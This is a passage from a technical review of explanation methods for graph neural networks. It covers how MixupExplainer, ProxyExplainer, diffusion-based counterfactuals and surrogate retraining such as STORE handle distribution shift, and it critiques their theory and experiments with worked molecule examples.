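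The advantage of this approach is that every prediction comes from the model being explained, on inputs similar enough to the training data for its test accuracy to be informative. However, the added part of the graph, called the filler here, also affects the prediction. A good filler makes the graph realistic without influencing the label, but these aims often conflict.

A simpler remedy is to weaken the size penalty at the start of the optimisation, so that the first masked graphs stay close to the original. Zhang and colleagues object that the masked graphs still differ from the training data throughout the explanation process.

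### Borrowing the background of another graph

MixupExplainer, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes its filler from a second graph in the dataset. On a conference poster, Zhang and colleagues describe an explanation as a subgraph that one can mix with any random graph without changing the prediction. The formal version adds the filler $G^\Delta$ to the graph information bottleneck:

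$$\min_{G_{exp}}\ I(G,G_{exp}) + \alpha H(Y\mid G_{exp},G^\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(G^\Delta,Y\mid G_{exp})=0$$

The constraint requires that the filler add no information about the label beyond what the explanation subgraph provides. The uncertainty $H(Y\mid G_{exp},G^\Delta)$ then equals $H(Y\mid G_{exp})$, so the new objective has the same solutions as the old one. The benefit is that the explainer can approximate the objective by running the model on the subgraph plus filler instead of on the bare subgraph.

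The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the graph to be explained, A, and draw another graph, B, at random without regard to its label.
2. Run the explainer on both graphs to get soft masks $M_a$ and $M_b$.
3. Weight A's edges by $\lambda M_a$, which keeps its explanation, and B's edges by $A_b-\lambda M_b$, which removes B's explanation and keeps its background. Here $A_b$ is B's adjacency matrix, and $\lambda$ is 1 by default.
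4. Join the two graphs with a few random edges, which get random weights.
5. Run the target model on the joined graph, and adjust the explainer so that the prediction matches A's label.

The explainer can be GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, because only the loss changes. Two graphs rarely have the same number of nodes, so Zhang and colleagues place them side by side in one larger matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\lambda M_a & M_c\\ M_c^{\top} & A_b-\lambda M_b\end{bmatrix}$$

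where $M_c$ holds the weights of the joining edges.

For example, nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with one nitro group, has 14 atoms and 14 bonds. In MUTAG's terms, its correct explanation is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Let B be toluene, a benzene ring with a methyl group, which has 15 atoms and 15 bonds and contains neither NO₂ nor NH₂. Suppose the explainer is already perfect, so it gives the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds a weight of 1 and every other bond in both molecules a weight of 0.

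With $\lambda=1$ and one joining edge, the mixed graph has 29 atoms but only 18 edges: two from the nitro group, 15 from toluene, and the joining edge. The other 11 atoms of nitrobenzene have no bonds to one another. If the ends of the joining edge are chosen uniformly, it connects the nitro group to toluene with probability 3/14; otherwise the two are disconnected. The graph has roughly the right number of edges for a molecule, but its structure bears little resemblance to one.

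Zhang and colleagues prove that mixed graphs, which combine one graph's explanation with another's background, are at least as close to the original graphs in KL divergence as explanation subgraphs are. They divide every graph into an explanation and a background and assume that the two are drawn independently. Under this assumption, mixed graphs have the same distribution as the original graphs, so the divergence is zero.

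The independence assumption is reasonable for BA-2motifs, where the motif is unrelated to the random graph it is attached to, but doubtful for molecules. If the nitro groups in a dataset mostly sit on aromatic rings, a molecule with a nitro group on a random carbon chain is unusual. Chen and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism of MixupExplainer.

The proof also needs two assumptions that get less attention. The first is that the explainer has already found the right explanation in both graphs, which is false for most of training. If every mask weight starts at 0.5, every edge of both graphs has a weight of 0.5 in the first mixed graphs. So mixing doesn't remove weight shift. The second is that the joined parts fit together as they do in real graphs, which is false for the nitrobenzene example.

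On BA-2motifs, Zhang and colleagues got the highest AUC-ROC with $\lambda=0.1$ and a single joining edge, a setting that is also far from the theory. According to the formula, A's explanation then has a weight of at most 0.1, while B's motif keeps a weight of at least 0.9. If A contains a house and B a ring, the model receives an almost intact ring graph with a very faint house, and the loss rewards the explainer when the model outputs "house". The method beat the baselines for every $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1, so its advantage doesn't depend on this setting, but the theorem can't explain why this setting worked best.

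### Generating the background

ProxyExplainer, which the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues introduces, trains a network to produce the filler. It estimates the label probability as an average over proxy graphs $\tilde G$:

$$P(Y\mid G_{exp}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde G\sim Q_\phi(\tilde G\mid G_{exp})}\big[P(Y\mid\tilde G)\big]$$

$Q_\phi$ is the distribution of the graphs that the generator, with parameters $\phi$, produces for a given explanation subgraph. The target model supplies $P(Y\mid\tilde G)$. If it gives three proxies of one molecule probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of being mutagenic, the estimate is 0.8. The proxies have to satisfy two constraints:

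$$Q_\phi(\tilde G\mid G_{exp})\approx P_{\mathcal G},\qquad H(Y\mid\tilde G)\approx H(Y\mid G_{exp})$$

The first is that proxies follow the distribution of the training graphs, $P_{\mathcal G}$. The second is that a proxy is exactly as informative about the label as the explanation subgraph.

The constraints conflict if taken literally. If the proxies followed the full training distribution for every explanation subgraph, they would be independent of the subgraph, and every candidate explanation would get the same estimate. The constraints can sensibly be read as requiring each proxy to resemble some training graph that contains the explanation subgraph.

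The generator works on the two parts of the graph separately. An auto-encoder handles the explanation subgraph. It turns the subgraph's adjacency matrix $A'$ and the node features into one vector per node, and a decoder rebuilds the adjacency matrix from those vectors. The complement goes through a variational auto-encoder, which adds randomness. This network computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each node's vector, draws the vector from the corresponding normal distribution, and decodes the draw. The proxy's adjacency matrix is the sum of the two outputs:

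$$\tilde A = \mathrm{DEC}(Z') + \mathrm{DEC}(Z^\Delta),\qquad Z'=\mathrm{ENC}_1(A',X),\qquad Z^\Delta\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)^2\big)$$

The generator's loss compares the proxy with the original graph, pair of nodes by pair of nodes:

$$\mathcal L_{proxy} = \beta\,\ell_{edge} + \ell_{gap} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{KL}$$

Let $\tilde p$ be the proxy's probability of an edge between two nodes. $\ell_{edge}$ is the average of $-\log\tilde p$ over pairs joined by an edge in the original graph, $\ell_{gap}$ is the average of $-\log(1-\tilde p)$ over all other pairs, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. (The paper describes the first two terms as a cross-entropy but omits the minus signs this requires.) Averaging the two groups separately keeps the many absent edges from outweighing the few present ones. $\mathcal L_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the complement's vectors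 and a standard normal distribution. A large $\lambda$ (unrelated to MixupExplainer's $\lambda$) pushes the vectors towards pure noise.

Training alternates between several updates to the generator, with the explainer fixed, and one update to the explainer. The explainer is essentially PGExplainer's scoring network with a new loss, which combines the model's error on the proxy with a penalty that pulls each edge's probability towards a preset value $r$.

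For nitrobenzene, a perfect explainer sends the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds to the plain auto-encoder and the other 12 bonds to the variational one. The proxy has the same 14 atoms as the original, whereas MixupExplainer's has 29. A good reconstruction might give each of the 14 bonds a probability of 0.9 and each of the 77 unbonded pairs 0.05. With $\beta=1$, the first two terms of the loss then total only 0.16. But the unbonded pairs have a combined weight of 3.85, nearly that of four extra bonds, spread across the molecule. As the paper describes the method, the proxy is this matrix of probabilities rather than a graph with definite edges, so weight shift remains.

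Chen and colleagues removed three components in turn: the variational auto-encoder for the complement, the $\mathcal L_{KL}$ term, and the reconstruction terms. Explanations became worse on MUTAG and BA-2motifs in every case, and on MUTAG the drop was largest without the reconstruction terms. They interpret this as evidence that realistic proxies are vital. But besides making the proxy realistic, the reconstruction terms are the only terms that train the generator to preserve the explanation subgraph. Without them, the decoder in the published algorithm gets no training signal. The explainer then learns from a model that receives more or less arbitrary graphs, so bad explanations are expected. A cleaner ablation would keep the explanation subgraph fixed and vary only how realistic the rest of the proxy is.

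### Label information in the filler

The generator's input includes everything the explainer left out. Suppose the explainer wrongly selects two bonds of nitrobenzene's ring. The nitro group is then in the complement, and the variational auto-encoder reconstructs it. The proxy therefore contains a nitro group, so the model predicts "mutagenic" and the wrong explanation gets a low loss.

A perfect generator would return the original graph whatever the mask, because the explanation and the complement always add up to the original. The prediction would then be right for every candidate explanation, and the candidates would differ only in their size penalty. ProxyExplainer can therefore learn only because its generator is imperfect. Noise disturbs the complement but not the explanation subgraph, so the prediction stays right more often when the explanation subgraph contains the nitro group.

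This makes the amount of noise critical, because the filler reveals the label if there is too little and the proxy stops resembling a molecule if there is too much. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of $\mathcal L_{KL}$ from 0.01 to 1 on four datasets and report that ProxyExplainer consistently beat MixupExplainer for weights between 0.25 and 1. The lower limit is consistent with this explanation, since a small weight permits near-perfect copying, though they don't offer it themselves.

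MixupExplainer handles the wrong selection better. Two ring bonds from nitrobenzene mixed with toluene contain no nitro group, so a model that looks for one should predict "harmless", and the explainer incurs a large loss. (The nitrogen and oxygen atoms are still in the graph, without their bonds, so a model that relies on atom types could still get the label right. The same is true of ProxyExplainer.)

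MixupExplainer's filler can also contain label information, but about B. Zhang and colleagues call it a "safe assumption" that the filler is uninformative, since they draw B without looking at its label. This makes the filler independent of A's label, but the target model classifies the whole mixed graph. If B is aniline, a benzene ring with an NH₂ group, and the explainer fails to mark that group, the mixed graph contains a mutagenic group whatever comes from A. Even a correct explanation then gets a high loss if A is harmless, while an empty one gets a low loss if A is mutagenic. Because B is random, these errors average out over many draws, whereas ProxyExplainer's leak favours wrong explanations in every draw.

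MixupExplainer's filler has no systematic connection with the label, but the resulting graph may be unusual. ProxyExplainer takes its filler from the original graph, which keeps the result closer to the original but means that the filler can contain information about the label.

The journal article *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Salehi and Schafir, 2026) extends the proxy-graph approach. It derives the difference in distribution between explanation subgraphs and whole graphs from formal criteria of sufficiency and minimality, and builds proxies by both parametric and non-parametric optimisation. The ProxyExplainer paper uses "non-parametric" for mixing with another graph, so the extension seems to bring the two kinds of filler into one framework. The theory strengthens the case that structural shift is inherent in small explanations,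 but it doesn't by itself stop a filler from containing label information.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address leakage in the other direction in *Beyond Soft Masks*. They argue that the soft masks in earlier mixing methods never fully remove the irrelevant part of A. If nitrobenzene's 12 background bonds each keep a weight of 0.1, their combined weight is 1.2, more than half that of the nitro group's two bonds, and all of it enters the mixed graph. HPME, the method they propose, extracts a discrete subgraph instead. As with PGExplainer, sampling discrete edges would block gradients, so HPME uses graph pooling, which groups nodes into larger units. It also limits how much information the subgraph can contain, and then mixes graphs by replacing whole structures.

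Hard replacement should remove both faint leftovers and fractional weights. It can't help if the explainer picks the wrong structure, because a discrete background may still include a nitro group at full weight.

Another way to avoid leakage is to use no filler. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, keep the target model fixed and compare internal vectors rather than predictions. Their method, IDEA, first learns two small collections of reference vectors. It trains the first so that the model assigns equal probability to every class, and the second so that the model's prediction matches the original. The vectors in the second collection serve as prototypes of explanatory structure. IDEA then measures how close the whole graph and the explanation subgraph are to each prototype, and trains the explainer to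 make the two sets of distances match.

Yin and colleagues say that this avoids the mismatch between the distributions. But the target model's layers still compute the subgraph's vector from the subgraph alone. If those layers respond erratically to an isolated nitro group, the distances to the prototypes will be erratic too.

### Realistic graphs that change the prediction

Counterfactual explanations instead identify the smallest change to the graph that would alter the prediction. A mismatch with the training data is more dangerous for these explanations, because a search for any graph with a different prediction will accept one on which the model makes a mistake, much as an adversarial attack would.

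Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, give an example from a dataset whose classes are trees and cycles. An earlier method, CF-GNNExplainer, looks for counterfactuals by deleting edges. Starting from a tree, it found a graph that the model classified as a cycle with high probability. The graph contained no cycle, because deleting edges from a tree cannot create one, so a real counterfactual has to add edges.

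D4Explainer allows this. It uses diffusion, a technique in which a network learns to undo random noise. The noise switches entries of the adjacency matrix between present and absent, a little more at each step, until the graph is random. A denoising network takes a noisy graph and predicts a clean one, with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{dist} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{cf},\qquad \mathcal L_{cf} = -\mathbb E\log\big(1-f(\tilde G)_{\hat y}\big)$$

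where $\hat y$ is the class predicted for the original graph. If the model still gives that class a probability of 0.9, the second loss is 2.30, and at 0.2 it falls to 0.22. The first loss is a cross-entropy with the original graph, the same idea that ProxyExplainer later adopted. It is zero for an exact copy, but an exact copy can't change the prediction, so the two losses push against each other. In ProxyExplainer, by contrast, a copy satisfies both the generator and the model.

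$\mathcal L_{dist}$ gives each noise level a weight of $1-2\bar\beta_t+1/T$, where $\bar\beta_t$ is the probability that an entry has flipped after $t$ of $T$ steps. This weight falls as $\bar\beta_t$ rises, so it emphasises the less noisy, easier cases, although Chen and colleagues say in the D4Explainer paper that it emphasises the noisier, harder ones.

In *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* (AAAI 2026), Chen, He and colleagues present ICExplainer, which uses the same weighting, and they describe it correctly. They argue that D4Explainer doesn't always capture the variety of real graphs. They add a second network that summarises the input graph in a latent vector, which guides the denoiser as it rebuilds the graph. When they raised the weight on changing the prediction, results on BA-2motifs eventually got worse. They suspect that the explainer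 then changes graphs so much that the graphs leave the training distribution. Weights between 0.005 and 0.1 worked best.

Both methods change only edges. This is a limitation for molecules, because an added bond can give an atom more bonds than its element allows, and neither method's loss function includes rules of chemistry. The D4Explainer paper leaves changes to node features for future work and warns that the method may not scale to large graphs, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

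### Measuring how typical a graph is

All these methods rest on the claim that their graphs resemble the training data. The usual evidence is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of graphs. It starts from a similarity $k$ between the histograms of two graphs, for example the histograms of how many neighbours their nodes have. The squared distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

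where $x$ and $x'$ come from one collection and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. It is zero when the two collections have the same distribution of histograms. The papers compute it for three properties and add up the results: node degrees, clustering coefficients (how often two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other), and the spectrum, which is a set of eigenvalues that reflects the graph's overall shape.

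In the ProxyExplainer experiments, Chen and colleagues measured the distance from the original graphs to the correct explanation subgraphs, to PGExplainer's explanations and to their proxies:

| Dataset | Correct explanations | PGExplainer's explanations | Proxy graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.032 | 0.813 | 0.317 |
| Benzene | 1.147 | 0.558 | 0.341 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 1.479 | 1.123 | 0.237 |

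The proxies' distance is 69% lower on MUTAG and 84% lower on Alkane-Carbonyl than that of the correct explanations. Almost all of this reduction comes from the degree and spectrum distances. The clustering distance is tiny throughout, and on MUTAG it is slightly larger for the proxies (0.009) than for the fragments (0.003).

The table confirms that fragments are structurally unusual and that proxies are less so. But the comparison favors the proxies, because they are nearly full-sized graphs. MixupExplainer's mixed graphs would have been a more demanding baseline than fragments. A generator that copied its input would get a perfect score, even though the explainer could learn nothing from its output.

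On most datasets, changing the explanation graph brings the target model's vector for it closer to the vector for the original graph. Chen and colleagues compared the vectors for each original graph with those for its correct explanation and its proxy. On BA-2motifs, the average cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.571 for explanations and 0.916 for proxies. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, it was 0.904 for explanations and 0.908 for proxies. Zhang and colleagues found that MixupExplainer raised the similarity from 0.579 to 0.901 on BA-2motifs and from 0.775 to 0.852 on MUTAG, but lowered it slightly on Tree-Circles.

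Zhang and colleagues also report a strong and statistically significant correlation between these gains and the gains in AUC-ROC, and attribute the better explanations to the smaller shift. The link may well be real, but its strength in their dataset averages depends on one of the six datasets, BA-Shapes. Across all six, the correlation between the gain in cosine similarity and the gain in AUC-ROC is only 0.34 for GNNExplainer and 0.38 for PGExplainer. Without BA-Shapes, it rises to above 0.99 and to 0.87, respectively. There is a good reason to exclude BA-Shapes for PGExplainer, which already scored 0.999 there. That reason does not apply to GNNExplainer, which had room to improve on its 0.884 but gained only 0.006, although the cosine similarity rose more on BA-Shapes than on any other dataset.

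D4Explainer's counterfactuals had the smallest summed MMD on two molecular datasets, BBBP and NCI1, and the second smallest on MUTAG (0.142, against 0.138 for SAExplainer). The sums aren't comparable across papers. For example, for counterfactuals made by deleting PGExplainer's top-ranked edges on MUTAG, the D4Explainer paper gives 0.190 and the ICExplainer paper gives 1.078.

In the ICExplainer paper, Chen and colleagues report almost the same MMD on MUTAG for their own counterfactuals (0.163) as for those made by deleting the edges that ProxyExplainer ranks highest (0.168). Their counterfactuals changed the model's prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 37% for ProxyExplainer's. This gap doesn't indicate a fault, because a method built to change predictions should do so more often. But the MMD can't show how many of the 84% are molecules that belong to the other class and how many the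 model misclassified.

The three statistics also ignore node features. For example, swapping the labels of the nitrogen atom and one hydrogen atom in nitrobenzene produces a hydrogen atom with three neighbours, which no molecule in the training set is likely to contain. The degrees, clustering and spectrum are unchanged, so the three statistics don't detect the swap, but the target model, whose first layer uses atom types, receives a very unusual input. Matching the model's internal vectors is somewhat better because they depend on atom types, but two graphs can have similar vectors after pooling and still differ in the structure that an explanation is supposed to identify.

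On benchmarks with known motifs, one could complete each correct explanation with filler that contains no motif and measure how often the target model predicts the right class. This check needs no summary statistics. Neither the MixupExplainer paper nor the ProxyExplainer paper reports this accuracy.

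## Retraining the model on reweighted graphs

Completing a graph with filler changes the target model's input but not the model. The alternative is to keep the explainer's graphs as they are and train a second network, the surrogate model, to handle them. The explainer then uses the surrogate in place of the target model. This avoids filler that could leak label information, but the explanation is useful only if the surrogate relies on the same graph structure as the target model.

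### Fitting a network to subgraphs

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, made an early case for a second network. Training selects the parameters $\Theta$ that make predictions on whole graphs as informative as possible about the label. Fitting the same architecture to explanation subgraphs would select different parameters $\hat\Theta$:

$$\Theta = \arg\max_\theta I\big(f(G\mid\theta);\,Y\big),\qquad \hat\Theta = \arg\max_\theta I\big(f(G_{exp}\mid\theta);\,Y\big)$$

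Measuring how much a subgraph reveals about the label requires the network with parameters $\hat\Theta$, but an explainer uses the one with $\Theta$. The network with $\hat\Theta$ isn't available in advance, because fitting it requires the subgraphs that the explainer is trying to find. Fang and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps, as in expectation–maximisation, a standard technique for finding two unknowns that depend on each other. They hold the network fixed and search for the best subgraph, then hold the subgraph fixed and adjust the network.

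Their method, CGE, adjusts the network only by removing parts of it. It puts a mask $M_2$ over the target model's parameters, alongside the mask $M_1$ over the edges, and minimises

$$\ell\big(Y,\ f(M_1\odot A \mid M_2\odot\Theta)\big)+\gamma\,\|M_2\|_1$$

where $\ell$ measures the prediction error and $\gamma$ penalises the size of the parameter mask. In each round, an ordinary explainer selects edges, which get a weight of exactly 1, while the others get 0. CGE then trains the parameter mask, restores the highest-scoring parameters to full strength and deletes the rest. The subgraph and the subnetwork both shrink from round to round until they reach a preset size. The pruning follows the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a much smaller one that can match its performance when trained alone.

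The parameters that survive pruning keep their values from the target model, so the subnetwork is more closely related to that model than a newly trained network would be. But CGE prunes separately for each graph, and it can choose among many parameters to reproduce a single prediction. So some subnetwork may well output "mutagenic" for two ring bonds of nitrobenzene as readily as for the nitro group.

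Fang and colleagues added CGE to six explainers and report improvements on every measure, though many are small. On BA3-motif, where the motif is a house, a cycle or a grid, the precision of the top five edges rose from 0.550 to 0.589 for GNNExplainer and from 0.675 to 0.684 for PGExplainer. The other two measures run the target model on the explanation or its complement, so the mismatch between these graphs and the training graphs can distort the results.

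In the ProxyExplainer paper, Chen and colleagues describe CGE's second network as a "student" of the target model and object that CGE needs full access to the model's internals. The objection is fair, but ProxyExplainer also needs the target model's node vectors and gradients through the model. CGE needs the parameters as well.

### Easing the size penalty

The simpler remedy mentioned earlier, starting with a weak size penalty, takes less compute because it needs no second network. The explainer lowers an edge's weight whenever the penalty, $\lambda$ per unit of weight, exceeds what that weight contributes to the prediction. With $\lambda=0.05$, for example, adding 0.1 to an edge's weight lowers the total loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than 0.005. If $\lambda$ starts near zero and rises later, the explainer can rank the edges while the graph is still fairly complete, and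 the stronger penalty then removes the lowest-ranked ones.

Chen and colleagues call this an "ad-hoc strategy" in the ProxyExplainer paper and credit it to separate work by Fang and others. Some evidence suggests that postponing the penalty does little harm. Luo and colleagues found that PGExplainer remained competitive without regularisation on every dataset except BA-Community. That result also suggests that the shrinkage forced by the penalty was not the main cause of poor explanations on those datasets, although removing the penalty doesn't remove weight shift.

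### The STORE algorithm

STORE combines a shrinking schedule with retraining. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Continuous*, present the same method as in *Robust Surrogate Modeling*, with some differences in wording and detail. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an explainer on the target model in the usual way, and score the edges of every training graph.
2. In each graph, mark the 90% of edges with the highest scores as explanatory.
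3. Draw a high weight for each explanatory edge and a low weight for each of the others.
4. Train a surrogate on the original graphs together with the reweighted ones.
5. Train a new explainer on the surrogate, using the original graphs as input, and score all the edges again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 70% of the edges, and then with 50%.

The last explainer provides the explanations. Nitrobenzene, which has 14 bonds, would have about 13 explanatory bonds in the first round, 10 in the second and 7 in the third. At STORE's usual settings, the third reweighted version has seven bonds with weights around 0.75 and seven with weights around 0.25.

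Reweighting removes no edges, so an edge that ranks low in one round can rank high in the next. CGE doesn't allow this, because each round of its search starts from the edges kept in the previous one.

In round $l$, the surrogate $f^{(l)}$ minimises

$$\sum_{(G,y)\in\mathcal G\cup\mathcal G'}-\log f^{(l)}(G)_y$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of original graphs, $\mathcal G'$ the reweighted set, and $y$ the label from the dataset. The pseudocode lists only $\mathcal G'$ as training data, but the loss and the surrounding text include both sets. The original graphs matter here, because they give the surrogate a reason to stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

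### Drawing the weights

Each weight comes from a normal distribution truncated to the range from 0 to 1. The two distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ but different means, $\mu_1$ for explanatory edges and $\mu_2$ for the others. Chen and colleagues fix two quantities in advance: the gap $\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_2$, and the probability $\alpha$ that an explanatory edge gets a lower weight than a non-explanatory one. Before truncation, the difference between two such weights is normal with mean $\Delta\mu$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, so

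$$\alpha=\Phi\Big(\frac{-\Delta\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\Delta\mu}{\sqrt2\,\big|\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big|}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Take $\Delta\mu=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.001)=-3.09$, and $\sigma=0.5/(1.414\times3.09)=0.114$. STORE draws the lower mean uniformly from the interval

$$\big(2\sigma,\ 1-\Delta\mu-2\sigma\big)$$

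so that both means lie at least two standard deviations inside the permitted range. Here the lower mean falls between 0.23 and 0.27, and the upper mean between 0.73 and 0.77. According to the pseudocode, STORE draws the means once per round, so all the graphs in a round share them.

A gap of 0.6 raises $\sigma$ to 0.137, so the two-sigma margin would require the lower mean to be both above 0.27 and below 0.13, which is impossible. The largest gap that margin permits is about 0.52. Yet Chen and colleagues report results for gaps of 0.6 and 0.7, which the published formula can't produce with $\alpha=0.001$. At that $\alpha$, the margin would have to be under 1.46 standard deviations for a gap of 0.6 and under 0.94 for a gap of 0.7.

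With PGExplainer, their results were fairly stable across gaps from 0.1 to 0.7, with the best AUC-ROC at a gap of about 0.5 on BA-2motifs and Fluoride-Carbonyl and 0.4 on MUTAG. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.001, changing the gap in this test also changes $\sigma$ and the range of possible lower means. At a gap of 0.1, $\sigma$ is only 0.023, and the lower mean can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.85.

The retraining weights cover only part of the range an explainer produces. A successful soft mask pushes the weights of non-explanatory edges close to zero, but in retraining, with a lower mean of 0.25, such an edge gets a weight below 0.05 only 2.6% of the time. It is practically impossible for 13 of these edges in one graph to all have weights that low. In a GCN, a node with three edges contributes 57% of its own average when each edge has a weight of 0.25, and 87% when each has a weight of 0.05. The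 surrogate therefore trains on graphs with moderately reduced edge weights and has to extrapolate to the nearly empty graphs that appear late in the search.

### Shrinking the explanation in stages

Chen and colleagues argue that soft masks are reliable for large explanation subgraphs but unreliable for small ones, which require down-weighting most of the graph. Each round of retraining is meant to prepare the surrogate for a slightly smaller subgraph, so that the search can reach a small one in steps.

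But the first explainer doesn't search for a large subgraph. It trains on the target model with the usual loss, and the published algorithm changes only the cut-off between rounds, not the size penalty. If the mismatch distorts an ordinary PGExplainer, it distorts this one too. The generous cut-off helps because a bad ranking does little damage when STORE marks only a few edges as unimportant.

The table shows how quickly this protection weakens. The last column gives the probability that both bonds of a nitro group stay among the explanatory edges if the explainer ranks the edges of a 31-edge molecule at random.

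| Share marked as explanatory | Edges in BA-2motifs | Edges in MUTAG | Random ranking retains the nitro group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | 28 | 81% |
| 70% | 18 | 22 | 50% |
| 50% | 13 | 15 | 23% |
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 8% |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 0.6% |

If the cut-off were 10% from the start, a random ranking would almost always give a nitro bond a low weight. The staged schedule gives the explainer a chance to improve before the cut-off becomes strict. The schedule also stops early. A house motif has 6 edges and a nitro group has 2, so even at a 50% cut-off most high-weight edges are background.

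Fang and colleagues provide some evidence that CGE works better when it alternates in stages than when it extracts the subgraph and the subnetwork in a single step. They measured how well the extracted pair recovered the prediction, averaged over a range of sizes. With PGExplainer, the staged version scored 0.704 against 0.645 on the mutagenicity data and 0.562 against 0.504 on BA3-motif. A higher score means that the pair recovers the prediction better, but not necessarily that it identifies the edges the intact model used.

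For STORE, Chen and colleagues ran up to five rounds with PGExplainer and lowered the cut-off from 90% to 10%. On BA-2motifs, AUC-ROC rose over the first few rounds and levelled off after the third. On MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl, it peaked at the third round and then fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that small cut-offs remove informative structure.

Motif size alone doesn't explain this pattern. The three edges kept at 10% can cover a whole nitro group but at most half of a house, so the decline should have been larger on BA-2motifs than on MUTAG. A less accurate edge ranking on the molecules might explain it, since a nitro group that ranks sixth or seventh is kept at 30% but lost at 10%. The experiment also changes the number of retrainings and the cut-off together, so the decline could come from either. Running five rounds with the cut-off fixed at 50% would separate the two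 effects.

The main experiments use the three rounds at which the curves peak. A user whose data has no known motifs has no such curve and must accept the schedule without checking it.

### How a wrong first explanation can persist

Suppose the first explainer prefers the ring bonds of nitrobenzene to the nitro group. By the third round, if the error persists, the reweighted molecule has strong ring bonds and a faint nitro group, but its label is still "mutagenic". The surrogate can fit this example in several ways:

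- It can become more sensitive to faint nitro groups, which does no harm.
- It can rely more on ring structure, if that happens to correlate with the label in the dataset.
- It can learn to read the label from the pattern of weights.

The last possibility arises because PGExplainer scores edges using the target model's node vectors, which already contain information about the predicted class. If the explainer tends to highlight rings in molecules that the model classifies as mutagenic and carbon chains in the others, the location of the strong edges reveals the class. A surrogate that learns this pattern gives the right answer when the ring is strong, so the next explainer gets a low loss for highlighting the ring again. The explanation is then correct for the surrogate, even though it was wrong for the target model.

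*RAW-Explainer* avoids a related problem by freezing its evaluating network while the explainer trains. If both trained together, the evaluator could learn to rely on edges that the mask marks as unimportant. STORE also keeps the surrogate fixed during each explainer's training, but the next surrogate trains on that explainer's output, so the two still adapt to each other across rounds.

Several features of STORE work against this. The surrogate also trains on unweighted graphs, which have no weight pattern to read. Low weights average about 0.25, so a nitro group wrongly given a low weight remains visible, and each new explainer can raise its weight again.

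The spread of results across random seeds gives a rough check on whether errors in the first explanations reinforce themselves. If they generally did, runs with bad first explanations would stay bad while the others improved, and the spread should grow. For PGExplainer on MUTAG, the standard deviation over ten GCNs instead fell from 0.272 without STORE to 0.189 with it, and the mean rose. Self-reinforcing errors evidently weren't the main effect, though they may still have hurt some runs. AUC-ROC scores for each seed before and after retraining would show how many.

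### Random weights compared with informed weights

Chen and colleagues used PGExplainer to test whether training on random edge weights solves the problem, as it should if unfamiliar weights are the only cause. They replaced STORE's sampling with two alternatives. The random scheme gives every edge a random weight between 0 and 1, regardless of the explainer's output. The uniform scheme draws weights for explanatory edges from between a threshold $u$ and 1. It draws weights for the other edges from the same range, then multiplies each by a random number between 0 and 1. The table compares the resulting AUC-ROC scores with those of PGExplainer on the original GCNs.

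| Training weights | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.784 ± 0.031 |
| Random | 0.631 ± 0.282 | 0.513 ± 0.264 | 0.763 ± 0.035 |
| Uniform | 0.678 ± 0.241 | 0.757 ± 0.154 | 0.795 ± 0.022 |
| Gaussian (STORE) | 0.758 ± 0.232 | 0.774 ± 0.189 | 0.802 ± 0.020 |

On all three datasets, retraining with random weights gave slightly worse explanations than no retraining, though the differences are within the noise. On MUTAG, both schemes that use the explainer's ranking raised the score by more than 0.2.

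This is hard to reconcile with the theory that explanations fail because the model hasn't seen fractional weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that random noise disrupts learning. Another possibility is that a network trained on random weights learns to ignore them. It has to predict "mutagenic" whether the nitro bonds have a weight of 0.9 or 0.1, so lowering that weight no longer changes its prediction much, and the explainer can't tell that the bonds matter. Training on STORE's weights instead encourages the surrogate to rely on edges with high weights. On either account, the gain depends on the information in the first explanation, so a wrong one is risky.

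The exact shape of the distributions seems less important. With $u=0.5$, the uniform scheme gives a non-explanatory edge a higher weight than an explanatory one with probability of about 0.1, compared with STORE's setting of 0.001, but it still came within 0.017 of STORE on MUTAG. The Gaussian scheme has a sizeable advantage only on BA-2motifs (0.080), and even that could be due to chance, since the standard deviations over ten runs are above 0.2.

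### Where the surrogate is accurate

Chen and colleagues redrew their heat maps using the surrogates. The original GCNs were accurate mainly when all edges had high weights. The surrogates were accurate over a wider range of weights, and the gain was greatest where the ground-truth edges had high weights and the rest had low weights. The retraining weights barely cover the extreme of this region, so the surrogates seem to extrapolate.

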